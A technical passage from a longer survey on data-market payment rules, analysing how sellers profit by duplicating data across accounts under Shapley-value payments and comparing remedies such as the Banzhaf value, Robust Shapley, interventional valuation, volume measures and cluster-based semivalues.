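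Falconer and colleagues describe the danger as coming from spiteful sellers, who accept a loss to impose one on others, but A might also copy its data for profit. If B leaves the market, A can close the extra account and collect the full unit of revenue, since no similar data remains. A loses 1/12 of the revenue in each round of copying and gains 3/4 in each round after B has gone. Whether this is realistic depends on how easily B can return.

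An attacker may be able to reduce B's payment with data that has no value to the buyer, because the discount depends on similarity. Most shops' foot traffic follows a similar daily pattern, which anyone could approximate and upload from several accounts. If the buyer's model already uses the time of day, these uploads add nothing to the forecast and earn nothing. But if each has a similarity of 0.7 to B's records, ten of them would reduce B's payment to less than 1% of what it was.

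Falconer and colleagues therefore distinguish two levels of protection. A market is weakly robust if copying never raises the copier's payment, and strictly robust if payments stay exactly the same. The similarity discount provides only the weak kind. Strict robustness for every seller would remove both the profit and the harm, and they propose to achieve it by changing how the market values coalitions. (They call Agarwal and colleagues' rule "Robust-Shapley". Han and colleagues use almost the same name for a different rule, which involves no similarity score.)

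In the design by Ohrimenko and colleagues, copying can even benefit the rival. Every account that supplies data must also submit its own prediction task and pay for the improvement it receives, so a copier pays again for each extra account.

Suppose two hospitals share a task, and each hospital's model is 40% accurate when trained on its own data and 90% accurate when trained on both hospitals' data. Each pays for 50 points of improvement and receives half of the 100 points collected, so both break even. If one hospital enters its data a second time, its two accounts pay for 100 points and receive about 69 back, while the other hospital pays for 50 and receives about 81. The market still pays out everything it collects, so the 31 points the copier loses go to the other hospital.

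Ohrimenko and colleagues prove that copying doesn't pay in this design if data adds at least as much to a larger pool as to a smaller one, the reverse of diminishing returns. They note that this condition isn't necessary for the result. A more serious restriction, which Falconer and colleagues point out, is that every seller needs its own prediction task. Hospitals training a shared diagnostic model have one, but the shops selling foot-traffic records do not.

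## Changing the weight given to small coalitions

A discount for similar data depends on how well the market can measure similarity. Han and colleagues object that many applications have no good measure, and that a seller may alter copies enough to escape detection. They attribute the gain from copying to the weights used to average a seller's contributions across coalitions. Under the Shapley value, copying shifts weight from large coalitions to small ones, where a seller's data adds more. A market can remove the gain by choosing weights that do not shift in this way, without testing which datasets resemble each other.

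### A condition on the weights

Let $w_c^{(m)}$ be the weight that a payment rule gives to each coalition of $c$ accounts in a market with $m$ accounts. After $k$ copies the market has $n+k$ accounts. If copies are redundant, each of the copier's accounts earns something only from coalitions that contain none of the copier's other accounts. The copier's total payment is therefore

$$T_i(k)=\sum_{c=0}^{n-1}p_k(c)\,z_i(c),\qquad p_k(c)=(k+1)\binom{n-1}{c}w_c^{(n+k)},$$

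where $z_i(c)$ is still the average amount that the seller's data adds to $c$ other sellers' accounts. With diminishing returns, these averages fall as $c$ grows. They never fall below zero, because data that adds exactly nothing to a pool containing its own copy cannot add less than that to a smaller pool.

Han and colleagues prove that, under these two assumptions, a rule is replication-robust if and only if, for every number of copies $k$ and every size $m$ from 0 to $n-1$,

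$$\sum_{c=0}^{m}p_k(c)\;\le\;\sum_{c=0}^{m}p_0(c).$$

In other words, the total weight on coalitions of up to $m$ other accounts must not rise after copying.

An example shows why the condition is necessary. Suppose a buyer needs $m+1$ different datasets and pays 1 for each until there are enough. A seller's data adds 1 to any coalition of at most $m$ others and nothing to a larger one, so the seller's total payment is the sum of the weights up to size $m$. If copying raises that sum, the seller earns more by copying. Han and colleagues use a similar argument by contradiction. They take the smallest size at which the condition fails and construct a seller whose data adds nothing to larger coalitions.

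The condition is also sufficient, because any falling sequence of averages is a sum of such steps. Averages of 3, 2 and 1, for instance, consist of 1 at all three sizes, another 1 at the two smaller sizes, and another 1 at the smallest. If copying doesn't pay on any step, it can't pay on their sum. Writing $D(m)$ for the amount by which the total weight up to size $m$ falls, the copier's loss is

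$$T_i(0)-T_i(k)=D(n-1)\,z_i(n-1)+\sum_{m=0}^{n-2}D(m)\,\big(z_i(m)-z_i(m+1)\big),$$

and no term in it is negative.

The Shapley value fails the theorem's condition at the smallest coalition size. In the earlier three-player example, the first copy raises the weight on the empty coalition from 1/3 to 1/2. The theorem concerns rules that have to work in every market with diminishing returns, so a rule that fails the condition can still be safe in a particular market, as the Shapley value is for the two halves of a translation corpus.

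Han and colleagues also point out a simpler test, though it is stricter than necessary. A rule passes if copying doesn't raise the weight $p_k(c)$ at any coalition size. Such a rule is also safe for complementary data, provided that the seller's data doesn't, on average, reduce the value of coalitions of any given size.

### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value gives each coalition of the other accounts the same weight, which is $1/2^{n-1}$ before copying and $1/2^{n+k-1}$ after $k$ copies. Substituting this into the formula for $p_k(c)$ gives

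$$p_k(c)=\frac{k+1}{2^k}\,p_0(c),\qquad\text{so}\qquad T_i(k)=\frac{k+1}{2^k}\,T_i(0).$$

The first copy leaves the seller's total payment unchanged. The second reduces it to 3/4 of what the seller would receive without copying, the third to 1/2 and the fourth to 5/16, and the total tends to zero as the seller adds more. Agarwal and colleagues' discount uses the same factor, $(k+1)/2^k$ for $k$ copies, but their method requires measuring similarity to obtain it.

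The factor is $(k+1)/2^k$ because the Banzhaf value counts every other account as present with probability 1/2. Each of the copier's $k+1$ accounts earns something only if the copier's other $k$ accounts are all absent, which has probability $1/2^k$.

The result for a single copy also follows from an axiom in the theory of voting power and coalitions. Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, kept three standard axioms that by themselves allow any semivalue, and replaced the usual fourth with a requirement about mergers. If two players merge into one, the merged player must receive exactly what the two received separately. Only the Banzhaf value meets all these requirements. (Casajus (2012), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, later showed that symmetry need not be among them.)

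If a seller's original account merges with its copy, the merged account holds the same records twice, which are worth no more than the records once. The merger therefore restores the market as it was before the copy, so the two accounts together must earn what the original earned alone. With three identical accounts, merging two leaves a market with two, so each of the three earns half as much as each account in the two-account market. Every further copy halves the payment per account again, which gives the full formula. The axiom applies to any two accounts, so splitting a dataset between two accounts also leaves the seller's total payment unchanged.

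The same reasoning applies to other semivalues. If each other account is present with probability $t$ instead of 1/2, making $k$ copies multiplies the seller's total by $(k+1)(1-t)^k$. For one copy this is $2(1-t)$, so the seller gains when $t$ is below 1/2 and loses when $t$ is above 1/2. The Banzhaf value uses $t=1/2$, so one copy leaves the total unchanged. Leave-one-out uses $t=1$ and pays a seller nothing once the data has been copied. The Shapley value draws $t$ evenly from the whole range, so a copier gains at low $t$ and loses at high $t$. With diminishing returns, the gains outweigh the losses because the data is worth more at low $t$.

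### The Robust Shapley value

The Banzhaf value changes the weight on coalitions of every size. Han and colleagues also looked for a rule closer to the Shapley value. This rule had to work without information about who had copied data or how often, so its weights could depend only on the size of the coalition and the number of accounts.

A seller's first copy doubles their number of accounts, and each later copy increases it by a smaller proportion. A rule is therefore safe if each account that joins the market at least halves the weight on every existing coalition. When the number of accounts rises from $m$ to $m+1$, the Shapley value multiplies the weight on a coalition of size $c$ by $(m-c)/(m+1)$. This is at most 1/2 if the coalition contains at least half of the $m-1$ other accounts, so only smaller coalitions need a lower weight.

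The Robust Shapley value gives each of those smaller coalitions the weight that the Shapley value gives to one of middling size. With $h=\lfloor (n-1)/2\rfloor$, the weight on a coalition of size $c$ is

$$\tilde w_c=\begin{cases}\dfrac{h!\,(n-1-h)!}{n!} & \text{if } c<h,\\[2ex]\dfrac{c!\,(n-1-c)!}{n!} & \text{if } c\ge h.\end{cases}$$

Han and colleagues prove that a seller who makes $k$ copies is paid at most $(k+1)/2^k$ of what they would receive without copying, so this rule reduces a copier's payment by at least as large a proportion as the Banzhaf value does.

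In the three-player example, the copier's data adds 3, 2 and 1 to pools of zero, one and two other players. The Robust Shapley value lowers the weight on the empty pool from 1/3 to 1/6, so the payment without copying is $3\cdot\tfrac16+2\cdot\tfrac13+1\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac32$. After one copy, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/6, and the copier's total payment is 4/3.

| Copies | Shapley | Banzhaf | Robust Shapley | Leave-one-out |
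|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 7/3 | 2 | 4/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 5/2 | 3/2 | 4/5 | 0 |
| 3 | 13/5 | 1 | 8/15 | 0 |
| Limit | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Robust Shapley value satisfies symmetry, additivity and zero payment for zero contribution, but not balance. Its weights add up to less than one, so it is not strictly a semivalue. If adding data never lowers a coalition's value, every seller receives at most their Shapley value, and total payments never exceed the revenue collected.

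Under the Banzhaf value, payments to sellers can exceed revenue even with diminishing returns. Suppose a buyer wants any two of three different datasets and pays 1 for each. The revenue is 2, but each seller's Banzhaf value is 3/4, so the payments total 2.25. The Robust Shapley value pays each seller 1/2, or 1.5 in total.

This protection against copying reduces honest sellers' payments even when nobody has copied anything. Under the Robust Shapley value, the three shops would receive 2,833, 2,000 and 2,167 dollars, and the market would keep 3,000 of the logistics firm's 10,000 dollars. Under the Banzhaf value, the market would keep 750 dollars.

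### Costs to other sellers

Neither rule uses a similarity score, but under both, sellers still earn very little for data that several of them hold. If ten honest sellers have identical data worth 1, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/512, and the market pays out about 2% of its revenue in total. Under the Robust Shapley value, it pays out about 0.8%. The market cannot pay these sellers more than it would pay ten accounts belonging to one copier, because the two cases look the same.

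A seller can also still use copies to reduce a rival's income. If shop A copies its records once, the Banzhaf payments in dollars change as follows:

| Shop | No copies | One copy by A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3,750 | 3,750 |
| B | 2,750 | 1,875 |
| C | 2,750 | 2,375 |

Under the Banzhaf value, A loses nothing by making the first copy, while B, on the same street, loses almost a third of its income. Even a slight wish to drive out a competitor would therefore make the copy worthwhile. Under the plain Shapley value, the same copy would have left B with 2,417 dollars. Under the Robust Shapley value, A loses 333 dollars and B loses 583. Falconer and colleagues would class both the Banzhaf and Robust Shapley values as only weakly robust.

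The theorem also compares a copier's income only with what their own data earned before the copying. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) points out that the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out discourage genuine contributors from duplicating their own data, but remain vulnerable to "pure infringers", who bring no data of their own. Suppose one seller supplies all the data and receives all 10,000 dollars. If a stranger obtains the records and submits them too, the Banzhaf value pays each of them 5,000 dollars. The joint payment is unchanged, as Lehrer's axiom requires, but the original seller loses half their income.

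### Experiments from 2020 to 2026

Han and colleagues tested the rules in 2020 on the forest-cover and image tasks described earlier. For forest cover (the Covertype dataset), five honest sellers and one copier each held 1,000 examples, and the market trained a four-layer neural network. The CIFAR-100 test had four honest sellers and a copier who made up to three copies. They divided the images in three ways: every seller had images of all 100 classes, each had 20 classes to themselves, or each had different proportions of every class. For Tiny ImageNet, three honest sellers each held 2,000 images from 20 classes. Both image tasks used VGG-16, an image-recognition network from 2014.

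The falling average contributions in these tests don't establish diminishing returns for every pair of coalitions, but the proof requires only that the averages fall. Han and colleagues also compared individual coalitions on CIFAR-100. They found small violations of diminishing returns when the sellers' images were relevant to the buyer's task, and slightly larger ones when the images were irrelevant. Across every joining order for eight sellers, accuracy rose most when a new seller brought relevant images that complemented those already in the pool, but returns still tended to diminish overall.

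Han and colleagues found that the Banzhaf and Robust Shapley values, unlike the Shapley value, were replication-robust in all five settings. Leave-one-out was less dependable because it compares only two large coalitions. Their accuracies can be close, and training the same network twice can also give slightly different accuracies.

They also checked the formulas in a standard problem from operations research, where ten possible sites serve ten customers and each customer uses the best available site. One site's owner made up to 50 copies of it. The owner's Shapley payment rose towards the site's stand-alone value, while the Banzhaf payment stayed level for the first copy and then fell towards zero. Diminishing returns and the redundancy of copies both hold exactly in this problem, so the test confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about real data.

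Most of the more recent work changes the Shapley weights for other reasons. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) describes two such methods. Beta Shapley uses an adjustable family of weights to reduce the variance of the estimates, and Data Banzhaf uses the Banzhaf value because it is less sensitive to random variation in a model's measured performance. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) shows how to compute Banzhaf values exactly for nearest-neighbour classifiers. In its demonstration, added noise points receive a value of zero and the original points keep their values. This protects sellers from worthless uploads, but copies of good data still reduce the original's value.

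Weights that cope well with noise don't necessarily deter copying. In their 2026 simulation of a seller who spreads duplicates over extra accounts, Burnat and Davidson compared the Shapley value with other rules:

| Rule | Payment relative to honest level | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1.74 | 0.03 |
| Beta Shapley | 1.48 | 0.05 |
| Banzhaf | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.35 | 0.46 |

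Their version of Beta Shapley draws the probability $t$ from a distribution centred on 1/2. It therefore keeps some of the Shapley value's weakness, since a seller gains more from copying at low $t$ than it loses at high $t$. The figure for the Banzhaf value was also 0.70 when the seller altered the duplicates slightly. Even after 50 runs, the leave-one-out figure is too uncertain to rule out no change. The experiment is the best recent evidence that the Banzhaf value resists copying, although it used a simple logistic regression on artificial data with 60 examples per seller. The attack combined duplicating data with dividing it, so the experiment doesn't test the formula $(k+1)/2^k$ directly.

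A newer experiment, in *Rethinking Data Value* (2025), also gives some support to the assumption that copies are redundant. Adding two groups of exact duplicates did not change the model's total performance, so the Shapley value divided the same total among more accounts.

### If the market rescales the payments

Because Banzhaf values rarely add up to the revenue, a market may be tempted to scale them up or down until they do. This can bring back the gain from copying. For two sellers with identical data and one unit of revenue, the payments are:

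| A's copies | A, Banzhaf | B, Banzhaf | Total | A after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

When A makes its first copy, its own Banzhaf payment stays at 1/2 but B's falls from 1/2 to 1/4, leaving a quarter of the market's revenue undistributed. If the market distributes that quarter in proportion to the payments, A ends up with 2/3, the same share it would get under the Shapley value. The Robust Shapley value has the same problem. After one copy it pays A 1/3 and B 1/6, and rescaling these payments to use all the revenue raises them to 2/3 and 1/3.

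The first copy is profitable in many cases besides the extreme one of identical data. With diminishing returns, it leaves the copier's Banzhaf payment unchanged and reduces the payment of every seller whose data overlaps with the copier's, so the copier's share of the total rises. For the three shops, A's rescaled payment rises from 4,054 dollars to 4,688 with one copy. It then falls to 4,369 with two copies and 3,614 with three, because A's own Banzhaf payment starts to shrink faster than the others'. A seller can therefore still profit by limiting the number of copies.

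Han and colleagues' graphs of their experiments on real data show the copier's payment as a percentage of everything the market pays out, which is what the copier would receive from a market that rescales. The graphs are therefore evidence about rescaled payments in those particular markets, whereas the theorem is about payments before rescaling. In the two-seller example, the payment stays at 1/2 while the percentage rises from 50% to 67%, so the percentage does not always preserve the trend of the actual payment, contrary to what they write. The percentage can also fall over several copies even when the first copy is profitable, as shop A's payments show. Only the test with sites and customers plots the payments that the theorem describes.

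Burnat and Davidson also warn that rescaling can turn a loss from manipulation into a gain. They extend their bound on manipulation to rescaled payments only if the sum of sellers' scores stays nearly constant, but copying changes that sum. Their figure of 0.70 is for unscaled Banzhaf payments, and they did not test rescaled ones. A market could safely multiply every payment by a factor fixed before anyone submits data, but then the payments wouldn't add up to the revenue.

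## Changing how the value of a coalition is computed

The Shapley formula doesn't specify how a market computes the value of each coalition. If some value function made copies worthless, a market could keep the Shapley weights and still pay out all its revenue. Falconer and colleagues try to do this by changing how a trained model handles the data that a coalition lacks. In *Validation Free and Replication Robust Volume-based Data Valuation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2021) instead measure how varied the data is, without testing a model's accuracy.

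### Two ways to fill in missing data

Falconer and colleagues' market predicts a number, such as a wind farm's output in an hour's time. Each account supplies a feature, meaning one column of a table, and the market fits a linear model:

$$f(x)=w_0+\sum_i w_i x_i.$$

The model's loss $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability density it assigned to the actual outcome, so better forecasts have a lower loss. The buyer pays a fixed price for each unit by which the sellers' features reduce the loss.

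A trained model needs a figure in every column. To find out what shop A's records are worth without those of shop B, the market must put something in B's column. It can infer B's customer count from A's, since the two shops share a street. Or it can draw a figure at random from B's usual range, whatever A's count happens to be. The first method is observational and the second interventional. If $S$ is the coalition and $\bar S$ the set of missing features, the expected losses are

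$$L_{\text{obs}}(S)=\int \ell(x_S,x_{\bar S})\,p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\,dx_{\bar S},$$

$$L_{\text{int}}(S)=\int \ell(x_S,x_{\bar S})\,p(x_{\bar S}\mid do(x_S))\,dx_{\bar S}.$$

Under either method, account $i$'s marginal contribution is $L(S)-L(S\cup\{i\})$. The $do$ comes from Judea Pearl's do-calculus, which distinguishes observing that a quantity has some value from setting it to that value. Typing a number into A's column doesn't make B's shop any busier, so $p(x_{\bar S}\mid do(x_S))$ is $p(x_{\bar S})$, the usual distribution of the missing features. Falconer and colleagues take this step from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, who argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that it is the right way to drop a feature from a model.

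Training a separate model for each coalition is equivalent to the observational method if each model is the best possible. The interventional method needs only one model, trained on all the features, which saves a lot of computation.

### Why a noisy copy earns nothing

Falconer and colleagues' theorem splits an observational contribution into two parts. Let $R$ be the features outside $S\cup\{i\}$. Then

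$$L_{\text{obs}}(S)-L_{\text{obs}}(S\cup\{i\})=\underbrace{L_{\text{obs}}(S)-\int \ell\,p(x_R\mid x_S)\,dx_R}_{\text{direct effect}}+\underbrace{\int \ell\,\big[p(x_R\mid x_S)-p(x_R\mid x_S,x_i)\big]dx_R}_{\text{indirect effect}}.$$

The direct effect is the gain from having the true figure in column $i$, and the indirect effect is the gain from using that figure to make better guesses about the other missing columns. The interventional method never revises those guesses, so it pays sellers only for direct effects.

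Falconer and colleagues define a copy as $x'=x+\eta$, where $\eta$ is random noise that has mean zero and carries no information about the target once $x$ is known. A regression with enough observations gives such a copy a weight of zero. Changing a column with zero weight does not change the forecast, so the copy has no direct effect and earns nothing. They conclude that copying leaves every seller's payment unchanged, so their market is strictly robust.

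For example, suppose demand follows A's customer count exactly, and a second account offers the same count with added noise that has the same variance as the count. The second account's data would explain half the variance in demand on its own, so the observational method pays it a quarter of the revenue. The interventional method pays it nothing, and would also pay nothing to an honest seller whose sensor happened to produce the same noisy figures.

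Falconer and colleagues tested the two methods on their simulated wind farms, using hourly figures from 2007 to 2013. They fitted the model on the first half of the data and tested it on the second. The six sellers' measurements reduced the buyer's loss by 10.6% in the first half and 13.3% in the second. One seller then submitted four copies of its data. Under the observational method, that seller's payment rose and four of the other five sellers earned less. Under the interventional method, the copies earned nothing and the seller's total didn't change.

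### Two sellers with identical data

The proof works only if the regression can distinguish the original from the copy. But a seller can copy data without adding noise, as Falconer and colleagues themselves assume when they show that copying is profitable under the observational method.

Their regression starts from a Gaussian prior centred on zero, which acts like a penalty on large weights. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove that identical columns get identical weights under any strictly convex penalty, such as this one. If sellers A and B independently hold the same data, each column gets half of the total weight and each seller gets half of the revenue. If A also submits an exact copy, each of the three columns gets a third of the weight, so A receives 2/3 of the revenue and B receives 1/3, as under the ordinary Shapley value.

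More data doesn't help. Suppose the market's regression uses $T$ observations and a small penalty of strength $\alpha$, and A adds noise of variance $\tau^2$ to the copy. The copy's weight is then $\alpha/(\alpha+T\tau^2)$ times the original's. This ratio is always 1 if $\tau$ is zero, but otherwise it falls towards zero as $T$ grows. Removing the penalty doesn't help either, because the regression can then divide the weight among identical columns in any way, which makes the payments arbitrary.

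No other value function based only on the accounts' data would protect B here, because symmetry and budget balance would still give each of the three accounts a third.

The interventional method does better when the sellers' data differ. For squared error, with every variable measured from its average, the expected loss of coalition $S$ is

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-f_S)^2\big]+\operatorname{Var}(f_{\bar S}),$$

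where $y$ is the target and $f_S$ is the part of the forecast that comes from $S$. Expanding this gives terms for single accounts and for pairs, and the Shapley value splits each pair's term equally. The result is

$$\phi_i=2\,w_i\operatorname{Cov}(x_i,y).$$

(With ample data, these values add up to twice the improvement that the buyer pays for, because random figures do more damage than an absent column. The market must therefore halve every payment to balance its budget.)

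If A's data differs from everyone else's and the penalty is negligible, an exact copy just divides A's weight between two accounts, so A's total payment and everyone else's stay the same. The similarity discount and the Banzhaf value don't offer this protection. The protection weakens as sellers' data become more alike, because the penalty then has more influence on how the regression divides the weight.

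### Paying for unrealistic combinations

The formula can also give useful data a negative price. Suppose the target is exactly twice the first seller's figure minus the second's, and the two figures have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. Alone, the first seller's data explains 80% of the variation in the target and the second's 20%, and together they explain all of it. If the revenue is 1,000 dollars, the sellers receive 800 and 200 dollars under the observational method. Under the interventional method, the first seller receives 1,333 dollars and the second has to pay 333, even though the forecast would be worse without the second seller's data.

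This happens because the interventional method tests the model on combinations of figures that would hardly ever occur together. Falconer and colleagues acknowledge the problem but discuss it mainly as a consequence of having too few observations. When two features have a correlation of 0.99, for instance, the estimated weights have about 50 times the variance they would have with uncorrelated features. They point out that this variance disappears with more data, and in the meantime they suggest adjusted Shapley values or tests restricted to realistic combinations. But in the example above the weights are already exact, so more data wouldn't make the second payment positive.

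Researchers who use Shapley values to explain models' predictions have the same dispute. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional method for almost all uses, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the observational one for risk management because of these unrealistic combinations. Falconer and colleagues argue for the interventional method in a market because it pays most for the features on which the forecast depends most. Sellers in their market must keep supplying measurements after the model is trained, so the higher pay gives the most important sellers a reason to be reliable.

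*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) covers a more literal use of Pearl's idea. A coalition's value is the expected outcome if someone set the real quantities, not just the model's inputs, to given values. Even an exact copy would earn nothing, because changing it has no effect on the outcome. But the market would need a causal diagram showing which column is the copy, and a copier hides that. This method would also pay nothing for data that predicts the outcome without causing it, such as wind readings from a neighbouring farm.

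### Valuing data by its volume

Both methods from Falconer and colleagues measure value by how well a model predicts the buyer's target. Xu and colleagues object that a market may have no suitable test data, or sellers may not agree on which to use. *Data Valuation in the Absence of a Reliable Validation Set* confirms that the choice of test data can change the values significantly.

Xu and colleagues write a dataset as a matrix $X$, with a row for each data point and a column for each feature, and define its volume as

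$$\operatorname{Vol}(X)=\sqrt{\det(X^\top X)}.$$

For two points with two features each, this is the area of the parallelogram they span. Points in similar directions span a smaller area than points in different directions.

Copying inflates this measure. If a seller repeats the point $x$ another $m$ times, the volume grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+m\,x(X^\top X)^{-1}x^\top},$$

which has no upper limit. Repeating a whole dataset is even more effective: with ten features, a second copy of every row multiplies the volume by 32.

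Their correction, the robust volume, divides the space of possible data points into cubes of width $\omega$ and replaces the points in each occupied cube with their average. If $\tilde X$ is the matrix of these averages and cube $i$ contains $\varphi_i$ points, then

$$\operatorname{RV}(X)=\operatorname{Vol}(\tilde X)\prod_i\big(1+\alpha+\alpha^2+\dots+\alpha^{\varphi_i}\big).$$

The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much credit repeated points get. At $\alpha=0$ they get none. Xu and colleagues suggest setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 divided by the number of occupied cubes, which limits the gain from any amount of copying to about 10%.

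Take a dataset with the points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in separate cubes, so that $\alpha=0.05$:

| Data | Volume | Robust volume |
|---|---|---|
| Both points once | 1 | 1.1025 |
| One extra copy of (1,0) | 1.41 | 1.1051 |
| 99 extra copies of (1,0) | 10 | 1.1053 |

Altered copies are harder to handle. If $(1,0)$ lies next to the edge of its cube, a copy moved slightly across it counts as a new point and raises the robust volume by about 41%. Wider cubes leave fewer edges to cross, but they also merge more data that is really different.

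The method's guarantee covers only rows repeated inside one dataset. Burnat and Davidson describe it more broadly, as replication-robust by construction, though not against pure splits or paraphrased copies. To pay several sellers, Xu and colleagues put the robust volume into the ordinary Shapley formula. If A and B each hold the two points above and A submits them again under a second account, A's share still rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

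Their experiments also repeat rows within a seller's dataset. In one, three sellers held similar sets of hotel reviews, and one of them copied its reviews ten times. That seller's payment rose noticeably under the plain volume but seemed unaffected under the robust volume. The payment was also stable under a Shapley value based on test error, so a market that has test data may not need the robust volume.

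### What volume leaves out

The volume ignores labels, such as the name of the object in a photograph, so a seller whose labels are all wrong gets the same score as one whose labels are all right. *OpenDataVal* (2023), a benchmark of valuation methods, cites earlier work that often found this to be the main reason the method performs poorly in practical tasks.

Volume-based values also don't depend on what the buyer wants. Xu and colleagues valued used-car data using two test sets with cars from different manufacturers. Leave-one-out values changed a lot between the test sets, while the volume-based values didn't change. The paper presents this as consistency, but a Ford dealer and a Toyota dealer have good reason to value the same records differently.

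The link between volume and accuracy is also weak. Xu and colleagues prove that with a single feature, the dataset with the larger volume always gives the lower squared error on the pooled data, but this can fail with more features. They ran 500 random comparisons of equally large datasets in each of several settings with up to ten features. The larger volume gave the lower error more than half the time, but chance alone would give about half. They also compared the robust-volume payments of three sellers with payments based on test error. The correlation ranged from −0.94 to 0.92 depending on how they divided the data, although a correlation across only three sellers means little.

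A seller might also invent extreme data. Changing $(1,0)$ to $(10,0)$ multiplies both volumes by ten. Xu and colleagues put all features on a common scale, which limits this effect, but they exclude outliers from their analysis.

### Later geometric measures

*Data Reliability Scoring* (2025) uses labels as well as observations. It represents each reported label by the distribution of observations that go with it, and its score is the squared volume these distributions span. Wrong labels mix the distributions, which shrinks the volume. If two labels go with entirely different observations, the score is 1, and changing a fifth of each label to the other reduces it to 0.36. The score measures how reliable a dataset's labels are, but doesn't divide money among sellers.

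*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) describes a score that is much more sensitive to copies. The score is the logarithm of the determinant of a table of similarities between data points, after adding a millionth to each diagonal entry. Two unrelated points score about 0, and adding an exact copy of one reduces the score to about −13. If a coalition's value were computed this way, copies would greatly reduce it, but new honest data could hardly ever raise it.

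Mendoza-Smith (2025), in *Geometric Data Valuation via Leverage Scores*, proposes to value each point by its leverage,

$$\ell_i=x_i^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i,$$

which is the same quantity that determines how much a copy inflates the volume. A point has high leverage if few others lie in its direction. Each point's share is its leverage divided by the total, so the shares always add up to one, and the market needs neither labels nor any trained models. In a test on handwritten digits, a variant of this score chose which images to label and reached 84.6% accuracy, the best of six selection methods.

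Mendoza-Smith doesn't test copying, but the effect follows from the formula. After $k$ copies of a point with leverage $\ell$, the $k+1$ identical points have a combined leverage of

$$\frac{(k+1)\,\ell}{1+k\,\ell}.$$

If nobody else has data in that direction, $\ell=1$ and the seller gains nothing by copying. If two sellers hold the same single point, each has a leverage of 1/2, and a seller who adds one copy raises their share to 2/3.

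## Paying for distinct data rather than for accounts

When each account counts as a player, the Shapley value cannot protect sellers of identical data from copying, however the data's worth is measured. Burnat and Davidson argue that accounts should not be the players, because a seller can open as many as they like. Their quotient semivalue instead counts each distinct piece of data as one player, however many accounts it comes from.

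### From accounts to clusters

The market calculates payments in five steps:

1. It compares the submitted items and links those that seem to be the same data. An item can be a single example, a document, a file or a batch. The evidence can be identical contents, high similarity, a watermark or a record of where the item came from.
2. It groups linked items into clusters. If it links X to Y and Y to Z, all three belong to one cluster, even without a link between X and Z.
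3. It replaces each cluster with a representative, such as one copy of each distinct item. It can also keep every item and scale down their weights in training, so that extra copies don't give the cluster more influence.
4. It computes a semivalue with the clusters as players.
5. It divides each cluster's payment among the accounts that supplied it.

Let $C_1,\dots,C_K$ be the clusters, $R(C_k)$ the representative of cluster $k$, and $U(D)$ the performance of a model trained on data $D$. The value of a set $Q$ of clusters and the payment to account $i$ are

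$$\bar v(Q)=U\Big(\bigcup_{k\in Q}R(C_k)\Big)-U(\emptyset),\qquad p_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_{i,k}\,\varphi_k(\bar v),$$

where $\varphi_k$ is the semivalue of cluster $k$ and $a_{i,k}$ is account $i$'s share of it.

Suppose shop A submits its foot-traffic records again under a second account. The market links the two sets of records and keeps one copy, which leaves three clusters with the same values as the three shops had before A added the duplicate. With the Shapley value in step 4, A's cluster earns 4,000 dollars, or 2,000 for each of its accounts, while B and C earn 3,000 each. Each shop earns the same as it would have without the duplicate, and the market pays out all of its revenue.

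### Two conditions for exact protection

Burnat and Davidson prove that a manipulation leaves a seller's total payment exactly as it was if two conditions hold:

- The clusters and their representatives stay the same.
- The seller's accounts together have the same share of each cluster as the seller's one honest account had.

The first condition keeps every cluster's earnings the same as before, and the second keeps the seller's fraction of those earnings the same. This proof works for any semivalue.

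When the conditions hold only roughly, a second theorem limits the change in the seller's payment to the sum of four terms:

$$|\text{change}|\;\le\;A+L+D+2K\eta.$$

- Allocation leakage, $A$, arises when the seller's accounts receive a different share of a cluster than the honest account did.
- Escaped mass, $L$, is what the market pays for copies that it fails to link and treats as new clusters.
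- Drift, $D$, is the change in what the seller's original clusters earn, for example because an escaped copy now competes with them.
- Estimation error adds up to $2K\eta$ if the market estimates the value of each of $K$ clusters to within $\eta$.

The theorem doesn't cover manipulations that merge several of the seller's own clusters into one.

The bound can be far above the real gain. Suppose A alters its second set of records just enough for the market to miss the link, though the copy still adds nothing to the original. The market now has four clusters, and A's two clusters earn 2,417 dollars each, as they would under the ordinary Shapley value. The escaped mass is 2,417 dollars, and the drift is the 1,583 dollars by which the original's payment fell. The theorem adds these to get a bound of 4,000 dollars, but A gains only 833 dollars because the drift here offsets most of the escaped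 mass.

### Clusters with more than one owner

The second condition is hard to meet when some duplicates are honest. Suppose sellers A and B independently hold identical data. The market puts both in one cluster, which earns the whole unit of revenue. If the market divides that revenue equally between accounts, each seller receives half. But if A then opens a second account with the same data, A holds two of the cluster's three accounts and receives 2/3.

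In general, a seller who shares a cluster with $g$ other accounts and splits into $h$ accounts raises their share of it from

$$\frac{1}{g+1}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{h}{g+h}.$$

This is the same increase as under the ordinary Shapley value, so clustering followed by equal division does nothing for sellers of identical data.

Burnat and Davidson consider two other ways to divide a cluster. The market can divide it by true ownership if it has reliable records of who owns what. Or it can count the distinct items each account supplied, which requires a fixed rule for who gets credit when several accounts submit the same item. Crediting the earliest submission would make later copies worthless, but it would also pay nothing to an honest seller who collected the same data and submitted it second (whether honest duplicates deserve less is a separate question). The submitted data alone can't show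 whether two accounts with identical data have one owner or two.

### The main experiment

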